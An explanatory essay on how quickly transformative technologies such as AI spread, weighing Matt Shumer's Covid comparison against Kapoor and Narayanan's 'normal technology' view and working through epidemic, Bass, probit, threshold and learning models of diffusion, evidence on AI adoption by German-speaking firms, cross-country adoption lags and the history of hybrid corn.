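# How fast can transformative technologies spread, and what limits their adoption?

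## What is diffusion, and why is AI compared with an epidemic?

The diffusion of a technology is the spread of its use through a population, while habits, organisations and rules adjust to it. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy and lead to further inventions. Electricity is a familiar example, since the socket that powers a lamp also powers a refrigerator and a washing machine, which were of little use in a house without wiring. Many economists and computer scientists put AI in the same class, but they disagree about whether it will take decades to change how most people live and work, as electricity did, or only a few years.

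Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, argued for a timescale of a few years by comparing AI with Covid. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. Within weeks, offices and schools had closed. Shumer thinks AI has now reached the same stage of "something much, much bigger than Covid". The essay drew more than 55 million views in 24 hours, according to Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, a critical reply by Fortune's AI editor.

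Most of Shumer's evidence comes from his own job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours, and comes back to finished software that the AI has already opened, clicked through and corrected. He infers that people in law, finance, medicine and accounting will soon experience what programmers just have, and he cites an estimate from the people who build these systems that this will take one to five years.

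The rest of the essay is more careful than its opening. Shumer grants that robots are not ready for physical work, and that the effects of AI will take "some time to ripple through the economy" even if the underlying ability arrives by the end of 2026. He expects jobs to last longer where they need physical presence, long-standing trust or a licensed person who takes legal responsibility, and he expects compliance, liability and institutional inertia to slow adoption in regulated industries. He writes that none of these will protect jobs permanently, but they will delay the effects. His advice also depends on slow adoption. An employee who does three days' analysis in an hour can only impress a meeting if the others there have not started doing the same, and Shumer says most people at most companies are still ignoring AI. The essay therefore describes AI's abilities as advancing faster than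 people's use of them, a difference that the comparison with Covid obscures.

That comparison implies that change is fast, that it reaches everyone, and that nobody can opt out. A new respiratory virus comes close to meeting all three conditions, but a technology might meet any one without the others. The people who responded to Shumer disputed different claims among the three.

In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón, who teaches AI law, argues that Covid was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement cycles, liability rules and organisational inertia before its capabilities have effects. A founder who evaluates AI tools for a living faces few of these obstacles, and Pavón calls him about the least representative user on earth. The contrast seems right about the virus but only partly right about the spring of 2020, because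 governments chose to close schools when only a small share of people in most countries had caught the virus. The three weeks in Shumer's comparison therefore show that institutions can act very fast in an emergency, which AI has mostly lacked.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, a reply in the newsletter of the technology show TBPN, Coogan also makes a mathematical objection. Covid cases grew exponentially only at first and then levelled off, as any spread through a finite population must. Coogan expects AI's effects on daily life to follow a series of such S-shaped curves, with many bottlenecks and time for people to adjust. This objection does little to weaken Shumer's argument, since he was writing about the first few weeks, when a curve that will level off looks much like one that will not.

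Coogan's better point is that AI does not affect everyone equally. Anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everyone. Coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test software with little supervision, transform a programmer's work but barely affect a surgeon's. The surgeon may negotiate a cheaper booking system, but patients still want the surgeon to operate. A teacher may face more distracted pupils, but parents won't soon entrust their children to a humanoid robot. One reader commented that AI is like a Covid that infects people through a computer screen, so people with more hands-on jobs have less reason to care. Shumer's own list of jobs that AI will change more slowly also supports this point.

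Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, argue that AI is a tool people pick up and direct, not something that simply happens to them. They point out a tension in Shumer's account: he writes that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, then describes building whole apps from a few sentences that anyone could type. Chilson and Frazier are affiliated with the Abundance Institute and want more people to use AI, sooner. They fear that comparing AI to a deadly pandemic will push legislators to restrict it. Their argument is a good one about who can use AI, but it leaves out people who decline to use it while their employers or competitors adopt it. Those people still have exposure, which means being affected by a technology whether or not one uses it.

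### From invention to diffusion

Much of this disagreement is about what has to happen before a laboratory result changes society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan and probably the best-known statement of the slow view, names four steps. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision by an individual, a team or a firm to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the broader social process through which the level of adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require firms to change their structure and societies to change their norms and laws.

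In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies (how much a tool improves people's work) | A model can do a task, but not reliably |
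| Adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety is a concern |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

People who argue about AI's speed are often looking at different stages. Shumer's finished app shows invention and innovation. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, looked at economic indicators. In May 2026 American unemployment was still below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. Thompson concluded that much of the evidence fitted the case for treating AI like earlier technologies. Both can be right about what they saw. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such calm economic figures are consistent with slow integration,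 but also with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend money and effort on reorganising and see the gains later.

The stages also feed back into one another. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts summary that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed in draft, makes this feedback the centre of their argument. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of training, because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took about two decades, because their engineers had to learn from field trials. When a product improves mainly through use, slow adoption also slows invention. Software is closer to chess because a computer can run a program and check the result, which may be one reason programmers felt the change before other professions.

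### Deployment is not diffusion

A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Deployment means making a technology available, whether or not anyone uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish this from diffusion in a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long, and for what.

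ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. This is strong evidence that people may not use a technology even when it is available. It is weaker evidence that use must grow slowly, because one change in product design removed an obstacle that had lasted most of a year.

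The distinction also matters when people cite ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of launch as evidence that AI is spreading fast. Kapoor and Narayanan object that the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Spotify, which was at first invitation-only. They add that the early numbers reflect curious people trying something famous, and that the count had apparently only doubled a year later. That last objection is weaker now that more than a billion people use AI. But two months is too short for anyone to rebuild a working routine around a new tool, so the early figure could not have shown that the usual barriers to diffusion had weakened.

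The spread of a technology can be measured by breadth or depth of use. Breadth, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people or firms that use the technology at all. Depth, or the intensive margin, is how much those users use it. Most of a town's residents may ride a bicycle at least once a year, for example, but make most of their journeys by car. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but they show how much the two measures can differ.

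Even measuring depth of use doesn't show what people use the technology for. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, including those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

Kapoor and Narayanan first attributed the feeling of an epidemic to a cognitive bias, but later concluded that people were responding to something real, the sudden arrival of access to AI. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to adjust, because computers were expensive, connections were slow and there were few websites. By the time a household bought a modem, its members had often practised at work or at a friend's house. By contrast, new AI capabilities reach everyone at once. People have to decide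 repeatedly whether to use AI for some purpose, while others tell them they will fall behind if they don't, so not using it becomes something of an active choice.

### Why the change might take decades

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Readers often miss the second part of this claim. Kapoor and Narayanan do not predict that AI progress will stall, and they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also don't think AI's effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

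Kapoor and Narayanan draw part of their case from areas where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, including predicting crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical models, mainly regression, which is decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Kapoor and Narayanan explain the lag largely by safety, because a more complex model is harder to test for every situation in which it will be used, and regulators often enforce caution. For the rest of the economy, they argue that people and organisations are slow to change their ways, and they cite history, above all the decades it took factories to profit from electric power.

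The list of 50 is evidence of delay, but it covers some of the most cautious users. A court that assesses defendants has reasons to wait that a software company does not, so a long lag in courts is weak evidence of one in software companies. Outside high-stakes decisions, the case for slow adoption depends mostly on the historical argument.

The forecast of "decades" is also partly a recommendation. Kapoor and Narayanan call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they write that societies can and must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. Second Thoughts summarizes their view as a prediction that no fast path leads to an AI so general and intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep humans in the loop and maintain safety measures even when capable AI tempts people to drop them. The forecast could therefore fail even if its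 historical analogies hold, because governments and firms could choose differently.

Kapoor and Narayanan give decades as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 percent. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would diffuse slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan answer the self-improvement argument by saying that the main bottlenecks are in organisations, laws and the physical world, and that an AI system cannot remove these bottlenecks by improving its own design.

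## Do technologies spread the way diseases do?

The use of a new technology typically follows an S-curve, as the total number of people who have caught a new disease often does. Since at least the 1950s, economists have borrowed the epidemiologists' explanation that people who have the technology or disease pass it on to people who don't. But falling prices can produce much the same curve, and so can a gradual build-up of evidence that the technology works, so an S-curve on its own is poor evidence of contagion. The cause affects how fast a technology can spread, because one person can tell another about a chatbot in seconds, while price cuts and evidence may take years to arrive.

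### Contact and the logistic curve

Let p be the share of a population that has adopted a technology, so that 1 − p is the share that has not. Let r be the number of people one adopter would win over per unit of time if nobody else had adopted yet. If people meet at random, only a share 1 − p of the people an adopter meets are still there to be won over, so each adopter converts r(1 − p) people per unit of time. Multiplying this by the share of adopters, p, gives the speed at which adoption rises, written dp/dt:

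dp/dt = r p(1 − p)

The solution to this equation is the logistic curve. While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and adoption grows almost exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. Later, adopters increasingly meet people who have already adopted, so growth falls below this exponential pace. Adoption rises fastest when half the population has adopted, because p(1 − p) is largest there, and then slows at the same pace as it sped up.

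In the logistic model, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, p/(1 − p), keeps doubling at the initial rate throughout the spread, even after the growth of p itself has slowed. Going from 1 percent adoption (a ratio of 1 to 99) to 50 percent (1 to 1) therefore takes about 6.6 doublings, which is about 20 days if the doubling time is three days and 6.6 years if it is one year. Going from one person in 10,000 to one in 100 takes about as long, and few people are likely to notice a technology during that time.

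Cases of a new virus can realistically double every three days. In the University of Washington's *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* (2020), Sanche and colleagues modelled the Wuhan outbreak from travel and infection data and found an early doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days. Some estimates are longer. *COVID‐19 pandemic‐related lockdown*, an analysis of when countries began social distancing, found that a delay of about 7.5 days would double the expected deaths. It likens this figure to other published doubling times, though it also cites three studies that put the doubling time below four days. Even at 7.5 days, going from 1 to 50 percent would take only seven weeks. These times assume that nobody tries to stop the virus, but people did try to stop Covid.

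The logistic equation also has a flaw at the very start. If p is zero, dp/dt is zero too, so a technology with no users never gets any. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, deals with this by adding influence from outside the population, such as advertising or news coverage:

dp/dt = (λp + γ)(1 − p)

Here λ (lambda) plays the same role as r, the rate at which contact with adopters converts people, and γ (gamma) is the rate at which non-adopters take up the technology because of outside sources. The equation reduces to the logistic equation when γ is zero. If λ is zero instead, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so it doesn't follow an S-curve.

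*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, a 2007 working paper by the economist Peyton Young, plots a Bass curve with a contact rate (λ) of 0.75 and an advertising rate (γ) of 0.0025. If the unit of time is a year, advertising at first persuades 0.25 percent of people a year to adopt. Contact with adopters brings in more people than advertising once one person in 300 has adopted, and half the population has adopted after about 7.6 years. Doubling the advertising rate would cut that time to 6.7 years, while doubling the contact rate would cut it to 4.3. Advertising matters most at the start, after which the pace depends mainly on how readily users recruit others.

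Heavy news coverage at launch means a high γ, which can bring in many users before any of them has recruited anyone. ChatGPT's early user count is therefore weak evidence about λ, the part of the model that resembles an epidemic.

### Waiting for a lower price

In the epidemic model, everyone would adopt a technology if they heard about it. What holds adoption back is a lack of information about what the technology does and how to use it, according to Geroski's 1999 survey of the field, *Models of Technology Diffusion*. The leading alternative, the probit model, assumes that firms have different goals and abilities and so want the technology at different times, even if they all know about it from the first day. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits an early version of the probit model to a 1969 paper by the economic historian Paul David that remained unpublished for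 a long time.

Suppose each person adopts once the cost falls below what the technology is worth to that person. Let c(t) be the cost at time t, and let G(c) be the share of people who value the technology at less than c. Then the share who have adopted is

p(t) = 1 − G(c(t))

and p rises as the cost falls. If most people's valuations lie near the middle, with a few very high and a few very low, a steady fall in cost produces an S-curve. The cost first reaches a few enthusiasts, then the crowd in the middle, then the last holdouts.

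Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to the average buyer, and valuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $300. Its price starts at $1,700 and falls by $100 a year. Even if people in this market never talk to each other, the adoption curve stays close to that of a technology that spreads only by contact and at first doubles every year.

| Years since 1% adoption | Contagion, initial doubling time of one year | Falling price, no contagion |
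|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 84% |
| 14 | 99% | 99% |

The two columns would be hard to tell apart in real data, which are noisier than this. Yet speeding up adoption would require different measures in each case. Demonstrations and word of mouth would help if people lacked information, but if buyers already knew that the machine costs more than it is worth to them, only the subsidy of the three would help.

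The two mechanisms can also work together. Stokey (2021) points out that as a technology improves and becomes cheaper to adopt, early adoption by some users makes later adoption easier for a broader set. Early buyers then influence later ones without ever meeting them, which looks like contagion from the outside.

### Waiting for other people

Neither model covers someone who knows about a technology, can afford it, and still holds back until enough others have taken it up. Sociologists describe such people by their thresholds. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must have adopted before that person will. Young builds on a version that the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in 1978. Let F(p) be the share of people whose threshold is p or lower. Then

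dp/dt = k[F(p) − p]

where k measures how promptly people act once they are ready. The bracket is the share of people who are ready to adopt but haven't yet done so. If it shrinks to zero, adoption stops, however many people remain.

Two of Young's examples show how much depends on the distribution of thresholds. In both, about 16 percent of people will adopt without any example to follow, and everyone who is ready to adopt does so within one period. In the first population, the average threshold is 50 percent and thresholds vary widely. Adoption goes from 16 percent to 25, then 31, then 35, approaching 50 percent in ever smaller steps but never passing it. In the second, the average threshold is 10 percent and thresholds vary much less. Adoption goes from 16 percent to 72 percent in one period and reaches practically everyone in the next. An observer who saw only the first 16 percent adopt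 could not tell which population it was.

Adoption can stall much lower than half. In a hypothetical group of a hundred firms, one adopts unprompted, one adopts after seeing one other firm do so, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Each adoption triggers the next until all hundred have adopted. But if the firm that needed one example needs two instead, nobody follows the first firm and adoption stays at 1 percent, even though only one threshold has changed. This can't happen in a simple contagion model, where the logistic curve continues to 100 percent as long as adopters keep meeting non-adopters and r is above zero.

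### Waiting for evidence

Thresholds don't explain why anyone should care how many others have adopted. One good reason is that other people's results are informative. *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* (Young, 2005) contrasts people who adopt a product when they first hear of it with people who adopt only when earlier users' experience has convinced them that it is worth having.

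These learners respond to all the experience that users have accumulated so far, so a technology that a few people have used for years may persuade as many of them as one that many people have used for a month. The equation of the threshold model still applies, except that F now depends on this accumulated experience, which is the total of p over time, instead of the current value of p.

Young also derives how much accumulated experience a given person needs to see:

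τ(c − m) / [β(μ − c)]

In this formula, c is the cost of using the technology, m is the benefit the person initially expects, μ (mu) is the true average benefit, τ (tau) is how firmly the person holds the initial belief, and β (beta) is how many other users' results the person hears about. Someone who faces a cost of 10 and expects a benefit of 8 needs five times as much evidence if the true benefit is 12 as if it is 20. Technologies that are only slightly better than what people already do should therefore spread slowly, even when they are worth adopting. Isolated people should also adopt later, because they hear about fewer results.

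### Can the shape of the curve reveal the mechanism?

Young wanted to find out whether each of these processes can be recognised from the adoption curve, even when people differ in ways nobody has measured. Under pure contagion, adoption cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted. When everyone is alike, this is because the adoption rate is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at one half. Young proved that it remains true for any mixture of people, including people who differ in how easily others or outside sources can convert them. Intuitively, the most susceptible people tend to adopt first, so those who remain are on average harder to win over.

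Threshold and social-learning processes have no such limit. If many people are waiting until 60 percent of their colleagues use a tool, the fastest growth may come at 60 percent. Adoption can also grow faster than exponentially for a while under both processes, because each new adopter adds influence or evidence while a growing number of people are close to being persuaded. Of the two, only social learning has to slow down at the very beginning before it can speed up, because the initial optimists run out before the few adopters have built up enough experience to persuade others.

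These marks are easy to miss by eye. Young plots an ordinary Bass curve next to one that no contagion process could have generated, whatever the mix of people, and the two S-shapes look very much alike. To tell them apart, one has to calculate how fast adoption is growing relative to p(1 − p). Under contagion that ratio must fall throughout, but in the second curve it rises. Calculating it from survey data requires frequent, accurate measurements, and a change in a question's wording could easily hide the difference.

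Young tests the theory on American farmers' switch to hybrid corn, using detailed data collected by the economist Zvi Griliches. Adoption accelerated very strongly in its early phases. This is hard to reconcile with contagion, which limits how sharply adoption can accelerate even before the halfway point, or with the simplest learning model, in which adoption has to slow down first. Young argues that farmers try a crop once a year and see the results at harvest, and that a learning model in which evidence arrives in yearly batches can accelerate from the start. This is reasonable for corn, but it means the learning model fits the data only with an adjustment.

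Other explanations of the corn data need neither learning nor contagion. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches explained regional differences in the use of hybrid corn by differences in profitability, which is closer to the probit model. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, links the switch to a severe drought. Such a shock reaches many farmers at once and can make adoption accelerate even if no farmer is influenced by a neighbour. So the corn data give some reason to doubt pure contagion, but they don't settle which other explanation is right. Young also calls the method no substitute for good data on individual adopters.

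### Contagion among firms that adopt AI

Roman and Bertolotti (2026) observe in *Toward a new AI winter* that few researchers have built quantitative models of diffusion specifically for AI. Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023) looked for contagion between individual adopters among firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, one of the largest studies of its kind.

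The researchers began with the websites of 1.14 million firms in early 2022 and found about 248,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. They labelled 3,000 paragraphs by hand and used them to train a language model to distinguish real involvement with AI from mere mentions of it. A manufacturer that advertised a coffee machine with AI in it counted as an adopter, while a firm that only posted news about AI did not. In a check of 204 firms, the model had classified about 92 percent correctly. By this measure, 1.5 percent of firms had adopted AI, compared with around 10 percent in surveys from several European countries. Much of the gap presumably comes from firms that use a little AI and see no reason to mention it on their websites.

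Dahlke and colleagues could also trace hyperlinks from 380,805 of these firms to others in the sample, which they took as signs of a relationship. This let them look for three kinds of contagion. A firm might imitate others in its region or industry. It might learn directly from firms it is linked to. Or it might pick up knowledge of AI through intermediaries in a wider network.

All three were associated with adoption. In an industry where the share of adopters was 10 percentage points higher, a firm was about 2 points more likely to be an adopter itself, after allowing for its size, age, location and general innovativeness. The figure for regions was 1.9 points. Both are large next to the average adoption rate of 1.5 percent, but regions differed by much less than 10 points. Only about 6 percent of firms had any involvement with AI even in the leading regions, and a typical difference between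 regions, of about one point, was associated with a difference of only 0.2 points in a firm's chance of adopting.

Direct links had a weaker association with adoption than the regional or industry averages did, but links that ran in both directions had about as strong a one. Reciprocal links to firms that only talked about AI had no detectable association. The largest coefficient was for a firm's position in the network of AI adopters and the firms connected to them. The most connected position went with a 26-point higher probability of adoption than the least connected, though hardly any firms are near the top of that scale. Adding the contagion measures improved the model's fit only moderately, raising its pseudo-R² (a rough gauge of fit that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.207 to 0.245.

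The study cannot separate contagion from similarity. Suppose two software firms in Munich link to each other and both use AI. One may have learned from the other. Equally, they may have got in touch because both were already working on AI, an example of what sociologists call homophily, the tendency of like to associate with like. Or both may have hired graduates of the same university and would have adopted AI without any contact. Data from a single point in time would look the same in all three cases. Dahlke and colleagues say that their results are correlations and that adoption may lead firms to form links. They found the same associations in a survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms. A crude test on two waves of that survey gave a slight indication that changes in adoption over time went together with a firm's ties to the AI network, but it could not show which came first. Similarity probably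 accounts for part of the coefficients, so they are best read as an upper range for contagion.

Whatever the cause, AI adopters had many links to one another, even across long distances, but were at the edge of the wider network of firms. Only about 4 percent of firms had a link to any firm with knowledge of AI. The logistic equation overestimates the speed of spread when adopters mostly meet other adopters, because it assumes that everybody mixes with everybody. Dahlke and colleagues suggest that such closed clusters may explain why AI had spread slowly among firms in general.

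All of this was before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant hiring or finding specialists. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, report that general and generative AI have different adoption patterns. Dahlke and colleagues expected that large language models might open the closed clusters by reducing the expertise a firm needs. A firm that can try AI through a website depends less on knowing another firm that has done so, which means a larger γ in the Bass model. The 2022 network is probably a better guide to how firms learn to build AI into products and processes than to how their employees start using a chatbot.

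### Consent, learning and payment

Technologies spread most like diseases early on. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* explains that epidemics grow exponentially because each infected person can infect others, who become infectious in turn. A technology also grows exponentially while it is still rare if its users recruit new users at a steady rate. In both cases, spread also depends on who is in contact with whom. A virus can spread quickly through a boarding school and miss the village next to it, much as AI spread among firms in a few German cities but not in most others.

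After a contact, though, the two processes have little in common. A person who breathes in a virus does not have to agree to anything, learn anything or pay anything. A firm that hears about an AI system has to do all three, and it can stop at any of them. The models above are in effect accounts of these extra steps: the probit model describes payment, the learning model describes the search for evidence, and the threshold model describes consent that depends on what others have done. (Exposure to a technology, unlike adoption, needs no consent.)

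The extra steps slow the spread even if everybody eventually adopts the technology. Suppose each adopter brings in one new adopter in each round. If a round takes three days, the number of adopters doubles every three days. If each new adopter is a hospital that has to run a pilot, find money in next year's budget and train its staff, a round takes about a year, and so does each doubling. The technology is equally contagious in both cases, in the sense that each adopter brings in just as many others per round. Better AI may make hospitals more eager to begin, but the doubling time will not fall to a few days unless something shortens the pilot, the budget cycle and the training.

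Adopters can also change their minds. The logistic, Bass and threshold models, as Young presents them, assume that nobody gives up a technology after adopting it, at least over the period in question. Covid patients stop infecting others when they recover, but people who stop using a chatbot may actively discourage colleagues from trying it by telling them it was a waste of time. In a learning model, such reports count as evidence against adoption, so a bad early version can hold back a later good one.

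Unlike viruses, technologies can be deliberately improved, and so reach people who once had no use for them. Roman and Bertolotti build this into a logistic model by replacing the fixed population with a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. Growth can then level off and start again, as it has in computing, where a plateau in one measure of performance did not stop progress in others. Their model describes how technologies develop, not how individual users make decisions, but the same reasoning applies to adoption. A tool that has stalled at 20 percent of firms because it makes too many mistakes may start spreading again when a better version comes out, and this may happen several times.

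## How quickly have earlier technologies spread?

Over the past two centuries, a new technology has typically reached a country about four decades after its invention. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies, including electricity and cars, in 166 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

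Both figures are averages of adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The averages for single technologies in the WIPO study range from 2 to 119 years, and in the spring of 2020 tens of millions of people changed how they worked within weeks. So although the two figures seem to support the view that AI will take decades to change society, they don't establish it.

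### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

Few countries recorded when their first telephone or tractor arrived, but many have yearly figures that reflect use, such as the number of telephones, tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours of electricity. Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from how growth in these figures slows.

They think of a technology as a stream of improving versions. A country that has adopted only a few versions gains a lot from the next one, while a country that already has many gains little. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then settles into a steady trend. Without the adjustments for national income, the equation is roughly

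log(use) = a + bt + k log(t − T)

Here t is the current year, T is the year the technology arrived, a is the country's general level of use, b is the long-run trend, and k is the strength of the early burst of growth. Use grows at a rate of b + k/(t − T) per year. If k is 1, the burst adds 10 percentage points to annual growth ten years after arrival, but only 2.5 points after forty years. So if growth is still slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

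Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft applies this to merchant steamships and motor ships. The American curve was already quite flat in the earliest data, which implies that the technology arrived in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's steeper curve implies 1868, and Japan's, which was steeper still, implies 1901. The estimate for Nigeria is 1959. Japan had more shipping than Argentina despite the later date. The method can measure these two things separately because T depends on how the curve bends and a on how high it is.

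The dates depend on the assumption that b and k are the same in every country. Comin and Hobijn estimate both from American data and apply them to all other countries. They discarded almost a third of the 1,278 cases in the draft because the technology appeared to have arrived more than ten years before it was invented. Fink and colleagues could use only 57 percent of their estimates. The method fails most often where records are noisy or start late, or where war or decolonisation disrupted growth, so the averages mostly describe countries with stable histories and good statistics.

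### How much shorter have the lags become?

Newer technologies have arrived sooner. The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' averages, along with their estimates of how heavily developing economies use each technology.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Use in developing economies (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62 |
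| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Fink and colleagues report that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their own results. Only two of their 31 technologies date from after 2000, and these have average lags of 7 years (3G) and 2 years (4G). The average for all technologies invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure seems to better describe the whole post-war period.

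The shortest lags, those for 2G, 3G and 4G, measure deployment, while the others measure adoption. The data for these networks count people who live within range, whether or not they own a phone, so developing economies can appear to use 4G more than advanced ones do. It is also hard to decide when a lag begins. The 37-year lag for electric cars starts with a 1973 General Motors prototype, long before any carmaker sold a modern electric car in large numbers.

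The trend towards faster spread is probably real. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026), which accompanies the working paper, describes technologies as crossing borders at "unprecedented pace". Comin and Hobijn's draft, which has no data on 3G or 4G, found that the delay between invention and arrival was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. The delay shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so computers and post-war globalisation cannot have started the trend.

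An average lag is a poor forecast for any particular technology. In the WIPO study, the standard deviation of the lag is 35 years, nearly as large as the average. Differences between technologies account for about 58 percent of the variation and differences between countries for about 28 percent, which suggests that a technology's requirements matter more than the country adopting it.

### Why national use doesn't follow an S-curve

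An S-curve needs a ceiling, such as every household having a telephone. Even after reaching that ceiling, households can make more calls and buy second and third telephones. Counts of calls, flights or kilowatt-hours have no fixed ceiling, and can keep growing as long as people find new uses or become richer.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, tried to fit logistic (S-shaped) curves to 5,700 technology-country pairs, mostly using measures that reflect how heavily a technology is used. They judged the fit poor in 3,507 pairs, or 62 percent. In almost a quarter of all pairs, the data had too little curvature to fit a logistic curve at all. In others, the best-fitting curve implied that the technology had begun to spread before its invention. The exact figure of 62 percent means little, because about a third of the poor fits rest on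 a judgement that measures such as cars per person have no fixed ceiling, rather than on a statistical test. The share of farmland under modern crop varieties, which cannot exceed 100 percent, followed an S-curve quite well.

After a technology reaches a country, it can take generations to become widely used. France matched the 1910 US level of telephones per person 45 years later, Brazil 65 years later and India 90 years later, according to Comin and colleagues. All three countries had telephones long before they reached that level.

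Fink and colleagues estimate that depth of use in developing economies is 53 percent of the level in advanced economies, after adjusting for differences in income and in when the technology arrived. A country's depth of use combines how many people or firms use the technology with how much each uses it. The true gap may be larger, because the average behind the 53 percent seems to include the advanced economies. A regression in the same paper that separates the two groups gives 44 percent.

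*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found that the gap between rich and poor countries in how long they took to adopt new technologies narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used them widened. In the paper's model, these two trends account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Later adoption accounts for much of the growth in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use for most of it in the twentieth.

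### Hybrid corn: waiting for proof and for local seed

Unlike national averages, the spread of hybrid corn in the United States can show why people wait to adopt a new technology, because researchers interviewed the farmers and the government counted the acres planted with it.

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines. The seed loses its extra vigour after one generation, so a farmer who switches has to buy new seed every year instead of saving some of the harvest. Ryan and Gross report in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* (1950) that hybrid corn left the experimental stage around 1927, and that practically every farmer in Iowa used it a little over ten years later. According to *Agricultural Innovation*, an encyclopedia article, their survey covered 259 farmers. About 10 percent had adopted hybrid corn by 1933, another 30 percent by 1936, and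 all but two farmers by 1941.

Most of these farmers had known about the seed for years before they planted it. *Agricultural Innovation* gives an average of nine years between first hearing of hybrid corn and adopting it. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a 1955 Iowa State College report, gives seven. By either estimate, the slow spread of news explains little of the delay. Farmers usually heard about the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours' experience was the main thing that persuaded them to try it.

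Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted a whole crop of hybrid corn the first time. Most tested it on a small part of their land and expanded later, so the share of farmers using hybrid corn was well above the share of acreage planted with it. With one harvest a year, a farmer who wanted to see three harvests before committing the whole farm needed three years, however quickly news of the seed spread.

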